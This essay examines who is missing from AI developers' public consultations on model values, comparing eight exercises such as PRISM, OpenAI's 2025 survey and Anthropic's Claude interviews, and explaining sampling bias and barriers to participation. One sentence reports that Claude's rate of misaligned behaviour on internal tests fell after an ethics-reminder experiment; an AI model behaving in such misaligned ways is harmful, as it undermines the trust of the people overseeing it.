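# Who is missing when AI developers consult the public about AI values

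## What is collective alignment, and what does it need in order to hear from people?

Collective alignment means collecting many people's views on how AI models should behave and using those views to shape the models' rules, training or tests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the name for one of its research efforts. The definition also fits work at other developers, including Anthropic, which makes Claude.

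The practice exists because somebody has to decide how a model behaves. A language model first learns from a vast body of human writing. Its developer then trains it further, reinforcing some patterns and discouraging others. The large developers now publish documents that describe the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026. These documents settle questions on which people disagree, such as whether a chatbot should write erotica for an adult who asks, or how bluntly it should criticise a conspiracy theory. Many of the rules are defaults that a user can override, but OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) calls defaults "powerful" and gives this as the reason for wanting the public's help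 in setting them.

### From one answer to a model's behaviour

OpenAI's 2025 survey of about 1,000 people is a useful example because the company described every step from a participant's answer to a change in its rules. Suppose a nurse in Nairobi took part. Recruiters had to find her, and she had to be able to read English, though she could explain her choices in her own language. She then saw a prompt and four candidate replies. The researchers had picked the prompt because reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. She ranked the replies, gave her reasons, scored ready-made criteria and wrote her own. She did this for five to twenty prompts.

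OpenAI then combined her rankings with everyone else's. To compare them with the existing rules, it built the Model Spec Ranker, a model that ranked the same four replies in the order the Spec seemed to require. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements, which could lead to new rules, clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

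The researchers tried two ways of drafting those rules. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed amendments to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as a wish for the model to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the researchers acknowledge that reading by hand would not be practical with many more participants.

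Company staff then weighed the proposals against product changes already under way, safety policy, and risks that no individual ranking could reveal, such as large-scale manipulation. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. The higher a rule is in the Spec's order of authority, the less likely public input is to change it. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant.

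A model may not follow a rule even after its developer adopts it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), training can lag behind the document or teach something inconsistent with it, and the company runs a set of test scenarios to find the mismatches. To train written principles into a model, Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce example conversations, replies that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic can train later versions on all of these. If the nurse's opinion is kept at every stage, it slightly influences the training examples and test scenarios.

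Every step after recruitment uses only the answers that came in. The 80% figure describes agreement among participants, and the researchers could have computed such a figure even if they had left out an entire continent. The drafting model looks for disagreement in the rankings it has, and the reviewers argue over the proposals in front of them. The dataset OpenAI released includes answers from participants whom the reviewers overruled, but none from people whom nobody recruited, and nothing the later steps produce shows that those people were excluded. Census figures may later show that people like them are absent, but not what they would have answered.

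### Consultation infrastructure

Recruitment depends on consultation infrastructure, meaning the panels, platforms, languages, records and civic organisations that already let an organiser reach people and ask them questions. This infrastructure was usually built for another purpose. Panels are groups of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Platforms include the AI products themselves, where an organiser can question anyone with an account. A language counts as infrastructure when the questionnaire and the replies under discussion are available in it and the software can analyse answers in it. Records, such as censuses and address registers, let an organiser draw a sample and check afterwards who took part. Civic organisations, such as unions, congregations and farmers' associations, can bring together people who would ignore an email from a technology company.

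Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who works on citizens' assemblies, thinks AI platforms alone are now enough for a start. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she points out that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and passed a billion monthly users in June, and concludes that it is already possible to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week. This would reach only people with accounts, and she grants that the result would come from a "possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity". *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a less hopeful estimate from Young and others, who argue that participation will need infrastructure investment comparable to what commercial AI itself required.

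### Samples and the errors in them

Survey research has precise terms for the problems that inadequate infrastructure causes. The first round of Anthropic's Public Record, a series on public attitudes to AI, can illustrate most of them. It covered 51,993 Americans in late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

The *target population* is the group whose views the organisers of an exercise claim to represent. Judging by the weighting, the target population of the Public Record was everyone aged 16 or over living in the United States. The *sampling frame* is the list or pool from which the organisers can draw participants, in this case the online panel of the polling company YouGov. *Coverage error* arises when part of the target population is not in the frame. For example, an American without internet access could not join the panel, yet the weighted results are meant to represent her too. The method statement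 shows this gap, since Anthropic describes the survey's population as internet users but weights the answers to match all residents.

YouGov runs an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for pay. In a *probability sample*, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when a statistics office draws 2,000 addresses by lot from a national register. A *quota* is a number of places that the organisers reserve for a group. Anthropic set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Quotas balance only the traits they cover, and they do little to correct *self-selection*, the tendency of people who choose to take part to differ from those who could have but did not. For example, when a company invites its users to talk about their hopes for AI, people who are enthusiastic or worried are more likely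 to accept than people who are indifferent.

These errors matter because a bigger survey does not remove them. A bigger survey does reduce *variance*, the amount by which one sample would differ from the next by chance. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 98/√n percentage points, or roughly 3 points for 1,000 people and 1.5 for 4,000. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.6 points for its national figures, which is slightly wider than the formula yields, as is normal for weighted surveys. Its margin for Wyoming, where far fewer people answered, is ±9.1 points.

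*Bias* is an error that leans the same way every time. For an average answer, the bias from missing people is

bias = (share of the population missing) × (average among those reached − average among those missing).

The number of respondents appears nowhere in it. The Public Record provides an example. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% worry about AI taking jobs, compared with 70% of those who do not use it at all and 64% of the public as a whole. A survey that reached only the daily users would come out about ten points too low, whether it had a thousand respondents or ten million. With ten million, the margin of error would be tiny, so the wrong answer would look certain.

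The second factor in the formula also means that missing people do not distort the average if they agree with those reached. Anthropic found that 74% of its heaviest users, those who use AI daily both at work and at home, wanted government involved in AI, against 71% of the public, so a survey of heavy users alone would have been nearly right. Whether absence distorts a result therefore depends on the question, and organisers cannot tell from the answers they already have. An average can also hide a small group that disagrees strongly. Leaving the group out barely changes the average, but a rule about how a chatbot discusses that group's religion might be very different if its members were consulted.

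### Missing from which population?

Who is missing from a consultation depends on which population it is meant to represent. Anthropic, for example, has interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users. The only people missing are users who did not take up the invitation if the target population is Claude users, but almost everyone is missing if it is every adult alive. Companies do not always say which population they have in mind, and there are four serious candidates.

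The case for consulting all humans rests largely on the companies' own promises. OpenAI's stated mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit "all of humanity", which is hard to reconcile with consulting only some people. Humanity includes children, who are rarely surveyed, and the Model Spec already has separate rules for them.

A consultation of all adults covers the same population as a democratic election. Each person gets an equal say whether or not they use the product, and organisers can obtain proper consent. The minimum age can be changed, and Anthropic set it at 16.

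Users have the most direct experience of how a model behaves, and they live with its defaults. They are also by far the cheapest people to reach, which probably explains much of why developers consult them so often. Landemore defends starting with users by pointing out that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion. The analogy is weak in one respect, because women lived under those states and could press them for the vote, whereas a person who has never opened ChatGPT has no comparable leverage over OpenAI.

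The last candidate is everyone whom AI affects. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that people who use AI "or live with its consequences" should have a say in its making. That would include a translator who has lost her clients to a chatbot she has never used. Anthropic's own rules partly recognise people like her. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the users and businesses whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. Morally, this may be the best of the four populations, but it is the hardest to sample, because no register of affected people exists and somebody would have to decide who counts as affected.

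### How much weight companies give the answers

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were the lead authors, and the title page also credits Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in the process. Yet in an experiment three years earlier, Anthropic (2023) had turned the votes of about 1,000 Americans into 75 principles on which it could train a model.

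Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's meetings since then with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution. One session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Its rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Outside advice can evidently reach a model quickly when the staff find it useful. Anthropic invited these guests for their expertise and did not use sampling to choose them. One participant in such a meeting told Scientific American that everybody was keen to listen but that there was also "a question of what do we do with this information". In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic promised to track and report publicly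 what it does about the concerns people send in, but it did not promise to give the public's answers any fixed weight in the constitution.

OpenAI has gone further in connecting public input to the text of its rules, but it too keeps the decision inside the company. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across its departments approves the final version. OpenAI says it regularly revises the Spec in response to public feedback, as well as internal findings, policy changes and new products, and it credits public feedback with many changes since 2024. Constantin reports that when the company reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. Respondents to an open call like this are entirely self-selected, and most will be people who read AI companies' policy documents.

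Both companies consult the public but make the decisions themselves. This is normal in the field. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a review by Corbett and others, which found that most participatory AI research informs or consults people and seldom shares control with them.

Being left out of OpenAI's survey matters because the survey changed the wording of rules for a product with a billion users, and the company wants to extend the method to more people. OpenAI also used the survey as evidence that people worldwide "largely agree" with the Spec as it stands. That claim matters even if no rule changes, and its reliability depends on who was sampled.

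## Who took part in the largest exercises so far?

OpenAI's 2025 survey of "people worldwide" covered about 1,000 residents of 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Other organisers have announced larger numbers and longer lists of countries, but a country may be listed because participants live there, because one participant was born there, or because someone there visited a website.

Eight exercises, run between 2016 and 2025, are big or influential enough to examine closely. Most of the organisers found participants in one of three ways: they opened a website to everyone, invited the users of a product, or paid members of online panels. (Meta's Community Forums, which used deliberative polling, come later with that method.)

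### Open invitations

Researchers launched the oldest of the eight, the Moral Machine, in 2016. This website showed visitors a driverless car about to have an unavoidable accident. Visitors chose whose lives the car should spare, and the researchers varied the age, gender, fitness and species of the possible victims. Inside Science reports that they gathered nearly 40 million decisions in 18 months. Anyone with an internet connection who understood one of ten languages could take part.

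*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports millions of participants from 233 countries and territories. The study aimed to quantify what societies expect of machines that face moral choices, and it led to a research paper rather than a rule for any product. A country or territory counts toward the total even if only one person there took part. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critical review of surveys in AI research, relays an objection to the claim of global coverage: most responses came from North America, Europe and parts of South America, and very few came from Africa.

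Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries, speaking 70 languages, accepted. Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and improvising the follow-ups. It asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and a small research team analysed them.

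These questions about hopes and fears are further from a model's rules than OpenAI's rankings, and there was no step for turning answers into changes to Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the answers inform how the company builds Claude and prompted a new study of whether Claude improves its users' wellbeing. Anthropic has also used the interviews to study worries about jobs.

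Anthropic published rounded counts of respondents for twelve regions. The table below shows them alongside each region's approximate share of the world's population in 2025, based on United Nations estimates. The population shares could differ by a percentage point or so depending on where Anthropic drew its regional boundaries.

| Region | Respondents | Share of respondents | Share of world population |
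|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 29% | 5% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 19% | 4% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 13% | 20% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 11% | 5% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 10% | 8% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 6% | 24% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 4% | 9% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 3% | 5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 3% | 15% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 3% | under 1% |
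| North Africa | 1,000 | 1% | 3% |
| Central Asia | under 500 | under 1% | 1% |

North America and Western Europe have about 8% of the world's people but accounted for nearly half of the interviews. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have about 40% but accounted for 9%. Relative to population, Anthropic interviewed between 30 and 50 times as many North Americans as sub-Saharan Africans. The counts are rounded, so a more exact figure isn't possible.

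The regional mix of respondents may still match the regional mix of Claude accounts quite well. Anthropic cautions that the respondents were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. But findings about users are easily mistaken for findings about everyone. The company's report originally stated that 67% of people globally viewed AI positively, and a day after publication Anthropic changed "people" to "interviewees".

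### A sample of Americans

In its 2023 experiment with a public constitution, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public input into AI. The two organisations chose a much narrower target population, adults in the United States. Through the survey company PureSpectrum, they recruited 1,002 people who resembled that population in age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance the sample by race because PureSpectrum's tools did not track it.

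The organisers also turned away anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Recruits had to have read news articles about it or discussed it with family or friends. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a pilot without this filter produced poor data, even after they tried other ways of teaching participants about the subject. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, which means around four in ten had not. Some of those people would still have passed the filter, because it covered generative AI in general, but it probably removed a substantial part of the public from a sample the organisers describe as representative.

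The participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The moderators kept 275 of these and removed repetitions, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as keeping the model up to date with the news.

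To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and in this case it found two. The score of a statement s is the estimated probability of agreement in each group, multiplied together:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, which would just have missed the cut-off of 0.723. A statement scores zero if everyone in the larger group agrees with it but nobody in the smaller group does, so a majority cannot simply outvote a minority. This protects a minority only if it is in the sample and large enough for the software to detect, so people whom the filter had turned away could not block a statement.

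The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would work in much the same way. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two test models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and performed equally well at language and mathematics.

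This exercise connects participants' own words to a trained model more directly than any of the other seven. But it covers only one country, and Huang and colleagues list its small, American sample first among its limitations. For communities with little experience of AI, they recommend a longer educational phase and more time to deliberate. That would be better than excluding uninformed participants, though it would take longer.

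### Online workers in dozens of countries

Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere collected the PRISM dataset between 22 November and 22 December 2023 in an attempt to cover more than one country. They recruited 1,500 adults through Prolific, a company that runs an opt-in panel for online studies. Participants had to speak English. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

In the first stage, participants answered questions about themselves and wrote a few sentences of instructions for an imaginary AI model. The 1,396 who reached the second stage talked to real models. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".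 The researchers collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

The abstract describes 1,500 participants "from 75 countries", but these are the countries where they were born, and they lived in only 38. Someone born in Nigeria who has lived in London for thirty years adds Nigeria to the 75. She may well have useful things to say about Nigerian values, but including her does not show that Prolific can reach people in Nigeria.

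Prolific's membership shaped the sample in other ways too. It offered samples matched to census data only for the United Kingdom and the United States, with a minimum of 300 people each. For the rest of the world, the researchers set up 33 national studies, one in each country where Prolific had at least two eligible workers, and set quotas to get a similar number of people from each region. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, acknowledge that the result still leans white, Western and educated. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, report that over 65% of the participants were white and over 40% came from the UK and US, which have about 5% of the world's people. Most participants also knew the technology, since 84% had used a language model directly or inside another product, and only 10% were not familiar with such models at all.

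The researchers released the data for anyone to use, and it has been influential because others have reused it. For example, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes the instructions that the 1,500 participants wrote. Of these participants, 49% asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted views that experts reject or the public dislikes. They disagreed in this way even though they all spoke English and did paid tasks on the same website.

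The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, which also recruits through Prolific but repeats the exercise with about 1,000 people every couple of months. Participants meet on Remesh, a platform for large written discussions, for sessions of 15 minutes to an hour, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. They answer polls, explain their answers in their own words and react to what others have written, with AI helping to translate. The organisers have asked whether people trust chatbots more than the companies behind them, whether an AI could make better decisions than elected representatives, and whether a romantic relationship with an AI is acceptable.

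Published counts of participants differ. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of its 2025 work, *Democracy and AI*, reports six dialogues that year with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) gives counts for the first seven rounds, which each had between 971 and 1,280 participants in roughly 55 to 65 countries. The seven rounds total 7,522 participants, and the six largest total 6,551. The figure of over 10,000 may include other consultations, such as one in which about 1,000 Americans discussed political bias in AI, but it does not match the rounds that Hadfield and Konya analysed.

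The organisation also calls the project the world's "most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Hadfield, who works there, and Konya found that its participants matched the world's population closely on gender but poorly on finer breakdowns, using a measure explained in a later section. Both judgements can be true, because the alternatives are not very representative either.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes are among the organisations that have used the results to question their assumptions and decide what to test. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, also describes using the answers as a benchmark for AI models that claim to predict what a given group of people would say.

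### From OpenAI's grants to its survey

OpenAI began by paying other people to design consultations. In May 2023 it announced a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, and it later gave ten teams $100,000 each to build and test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave. The programme drew nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries, and members of the winning teams came from 12 countries. The people those teams consulted were a separate group, which varied by project.

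One team, Collective Dialogues, had Americans draft policies for AI assistants and produced guidelines with more than 72% support in each of three groups: Democrats, Republicans and independents. Another built a chatbot that questioned people about difficult scenarios and summarised their values on cards, which others could evaluate. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held focus groups online and in person, but struggled to transcribe them because speech recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog, Hiligaynon and other Philippine languages. The Ubuntu-AI team built a platform that pays African artists and designers for contributing their work to machine learning.

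OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) acknowledges that most of the grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people without good access to technology. OpenAI published the teams' code and set up its own "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

The survey of August 2025 followed from this, and one of its four core contributors, Tyna Eloundou, had co-written the report on the grants. The participants lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Others lived in Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya, Japan and several European countries. Participants had to read English, which OpenAI lists among the sources of selection bias. Including only Indians who read English looks better than including no Indians, but it may be more misleading if readers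 take them to represent the country.

The reported agreement of about 80% depends on the Model Spec Ranker, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model, as well as on the participants. The model had already been trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI thinks this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than what the Spec says. Agreement was particularly high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, where a model could predict the popular answer with little help from the Spec.

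OpenAI sorted the proposals that came out of the disagreements into clarifications and changes of principle. Clarifications covered cases where the Spec's principles already allowed what participants wanted but its wording left this open. Changes of principle went against the existing Spec. The company adopted some of the proposals for the Spec's next release, but it wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes, because participants had judged individual replies in isolation. A participant could, for example, approve of an erotic story without thinking about child safety. This is a fair point about the method, but OpenAI itself asked the narrow question and then gave the answers less weight because they were narrow.

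### Fewer countries, more languages

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, from 2025, covers only five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Together they have about a quarter of the world's people, most of them in India. Meta hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. Each annotator read sets of four replies to a message, picked the best reply in each set, and often explained the choice. The dataset contains 233,319 of these comparisons, and 66% of them are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Meta also assembled a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country.

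Before this, Meta had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples that matched each nation in age, gender, education and region. Professional translators translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four replies, three of which researchers had written or edited to express different values. One reply might appeal to faith and tradition, another to secular reasoning, and a third might balance the two.

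The survey exposed a problem that better recruitment cannot solve. People in all five countries varied widely in which replies they preferred, but when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, their replies were almost always secular and individualist. These replies matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that in most preference datasets, people choose between replies that models have written in the usual way. A devout participant can answer carefully without the data showing her religious values, because none of the replies expressed them. When the researchers used PRISM's original replies to train a model towards traditional values, the model barely changed.

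They remedied this by asking one model for four replies at once and instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". The share of requests for which at least one reply expressed traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. Meta used this method for Community Alignment, a dataset it released publicly so that other developers could train on it. OpenAI did something similar, generating three replies to reflect different opinions.

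### Exercises published since mid-2026

More recent work has not solved the recruitment problem. The Public Record, which Anthropic published in June 2026, is far bigger than any of the panel surveys above and includes people who do not use AI, but all its participants live in the United States. Anthropic plans to extend it to other countries.

In PLURAL, published in July, Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid online panels. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, for which trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face, reaching 156,658 people in 92 countries. The survey covers general values, such as whether children should learn obedience or independence. The researchers used language models to turn the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 examples of preferred and rejected chatbot replies. Nobody asked the original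 respondents about chatbots, so the examples are only an estimate of what they would have preferred.

The researchers went back to Prolific to recruit real people to check the guesses. They had planned to test models adapted to five countries. They found enough evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, but Prolific had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so nobody from those two countries judged the models that were supposed to reflect their values.

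*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey from November, compares the public with people who build AI. It was open to adults anywhere in the world, but only in English, and most respondents were millennials living in Europe. The researchers could not reach the elderly or rural communities with little access to technology. Of the respondents counted as members of the public, 30% worked in technology outside AI, although their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of that group.

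### Where participation is documented

The exercises above are among the best known, and their organisers are mostly American or British. A wider search finds more variety. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 projects in which affected people could influence an AI system, including many small ones run by charities, universities and city governments. He found 38 in North America and 27 in Europe, which together make up half of the total. Africa had 16, Asia 11, Latin America 7 and Oceania 5, and the other 27 were global or covered several regions. Asia is home to more than half of humanity and has fewer projects on the map than Africa, where Kenya alone has seven. (The figures are approximate. Counted by country, the United States and Canada have 48 projects, ten more than the regional total for North America.)

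Mushkani warns against treating the map as a complete count. He searched mainly in English and German and could include only projects whose public documentation he could find. A European city that must publish a register of its algorithms is easy to find, but a farmers' group in Bihar that advises a local developer in Hindi may never appear on a website. The map therefore probably understates participation in Asia, Africa and Latin America, by an unknown amount. The same bias affects anyone who wants to learn from earlier projects, because the available lessons come mostly from places where recruitment is easiest.

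The map also shows that the public rarely affects a model directly. Participants helped define the problem in 85 of the projects and took part in governance in 72, but were involved in training a model in only 16. Most of the eight exercises below were designed to supply data for training or testing models, or to change the rules that models follow, so their narrow recruitment matters more than their small number would suggest.

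### The eight exercises compared

The dates are those of the fieldwork where the organisers give them. Countries are places of residence unless the table says otherwise.

| Exercise | Who could take part | People | Countries | Languages | What they did | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, from 2016 (published 2018) | Any visitor to the website | Millions | 233 countries and territories | 10 | Chose whom a driverless car should spare | Research on moral expectations of machines |
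| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | US adults recruited through PureSpectrum and familiar with generative AI | 1,002 | 1 | English | Wrote principles and voted on them | Anthropic trained a test model on them |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Varied between the ten teams | Varied | Varied (team members from 12) | Several | Discussions, votes, interviews and focus groups | Published code; a permanent team at OpenAI |
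| PRISM, November–December 2023 | English-speaking adults on Prolific | 1,500 | 38 (75 by birth) | 99% English | Talked to 21 models and rated their replies | Open dataset for research and training |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | Annotators hired through a data-labelling platform | 3,603 | 5 | 5 | Chose among four contrasting replies | Open dataset for research and training |
| Global Dialogues, seven rounds | Members of Prolific | 971–1,280 per round | About 55–65 per round | Several, with AI translation | Answered polls and discussed AI in writing | Companies and governments used them to plan tests |
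| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Recruits who could read English | About 1,000 | 19 (over 50 by origin) | English to read, any to write | Ranked four replies and gave reasons | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | Anyone with a Claude.ai account | 80,508 | 159 | 70 | Described hopes and fears to an AI interviewer | Informed product work and further research |

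## At which steps do people drop out?

To take part in an international consultation, a farmer in Malawi or a market trader in Lagos has to get online, find a panel or an AI product that is open to them, understand the questions and spare the time to answer, in roughly that order. People drop out at each of these barriers, most of which existed before anyone planned a consultation. None of the international consultations was designed to exclude them. Each barrier changes who is left as well as how many, so the few Malawians who get past all of them will be unlike most Malawians.

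### Getting online

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates internet use every year. In November 2026, it estimated that 76% of the world's population was online, which left 2 billion people offline (ITU, 2026). The share online was 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. It was 79% among men and 74% among women, and 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas.

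The regional differences are larger. According to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), between 88% and 93% of people use the internet in Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet countries of the CIS. The figure is 77% in Asia and the Pacific, 70% in the Arab states and 36% in Africa. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) reports that city dwellers are 2.6 times as likely as rural people to be online in Africa, and 1.1 times as likely in Europe. Only 14% of rural people in low-income countries use the internet.

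ITU revises its older estimates as better data arrive, so figures from the two editions are not exactly comparable. The figure for low-income countries rose from 23% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the 2026 edition, too fast for growth alone to explain. The African figures may be somewhat low for the same reason.

These gaps determine who is heard even when an organiser recruits internet users evenly. The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* gives ITU's breakdown for Africa in 2025: 40% of men and 31% of women were online, as were 55% of urban residents and 21% of rural ones. About 56% of Africans online are therefore men. About 45% of Africans live in towns and cities, so roughly two-thirds of those online are urban. A random sample of African internet users would give urban residents about 50% more places than their share of the population.

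GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, found that mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, so lack of a signal explains little of the gap. The reasons GSMA gives include the price of phones, weak digital skills and a shortage of locally relevant content, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026).

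Owning a phone matters for consultations because panels and AI products usually require a personal account, and often a phone number to verify it. Some Africans whom ITU counts as internet users probably borrow a phone or go online at school or work. If a family shares one phone, whoever controls it is likely to be the member who signs up. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

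Data is expensive too. In the least developed countries, a basic monthly package of mobile data costs 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with a worldwide median of 1.2%. That is nearly two days' earnings every month for someone on an average income, and most rural people earn less. Unless the organiser reimburses them, participants pay for the data they use in an hour-long conversation with an AI interviewer.

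### Joining a panel

A person who is online still has to live in a country where the panel operates. PRISM and Global Dialogues drew their participants from Prolific, which accepts residents of most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. The exceptions are Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica. Prolific also accepts residents of Croatia, which is not a member. The eligible countries have about 15% of the world's population. No African country is eligible, and neither are India, China, Indonesia or Brazil.

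Researchers have nevertheless found Prolific participants in India, Brazil and many other countries outside the OECD. Perhaps those participants joined under earlier rules, or Prolific reached them through partners. Either way, the number of countries in a dataset doesn't reliably show where new participants can sign up today.

A mundane technical limit can stop people from signing up. People for Research, a British panel, welcomes members from anywhere in the world, but the outside service it uses to verify phone numbers doesn't cover some countries. In Africa, only residents of South Africa and Eswatini can use the main sign-up form. People in unsupported countries can ask to join another way, but this takes more effort, and they are the hardest people to recruit.

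The panel also has to pay its members. If its payment service does not operate where a participant lives, or requires a bank account she does not have, she has little reason to take part.

Some platforms do accept residents of poorer countries, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) give an unusually clear picture of who is on one in *How People Use ChatGPT*. To learn what people outside the West do with ChatGPT, they recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and collected their complete chat histories.

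| Country | Participants | Men | Aged 18–25 | Aged 36 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 77% | 52% | 15% |
| Nigeria | 243 | 53% | 23% | 22% |
| Brazil | 246 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Pakistan | 206 | 76% | 57% | 16% |

The researchers did not try to make the sample representative, and they warn readers not to treat it as representative of any of the four countries. It is useful here because it shows whom a paid platform recruits when nobody sets quotas. In India and Pakistan, three-quarters of participants were men and more than half were 25 or younger, while in Brazil most were women. Because the skew differs between countries, an organiser cannot apply one correction to all panels in poorer countries.

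Some of the imbalance may come from who uses ChatGPT or who is willing to share private conversations, rather than from Clickworker. But a consultation that recruited this way and reported "557 participants from India" would mostly have heard from young men who do paid tasks online.

### Using the product

Consultations that invite an AI product's users don't need panels, but they can reach people only where the company offers the product. Anthropic's list of places where people may use Claude includes South Africa, Nigeria and Niger. It leaves out Mali, Myanmar, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes such exclusions to legal, regulatory and security risks.

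Those may be good reasons not to sell a product in a country, but they have nothing to do with whether AI will affect the people there or whether they have views on how it should behave. Several of the excluded countries are at war or under sanctions, so the in-app interviews will have included few people living under those conditions.

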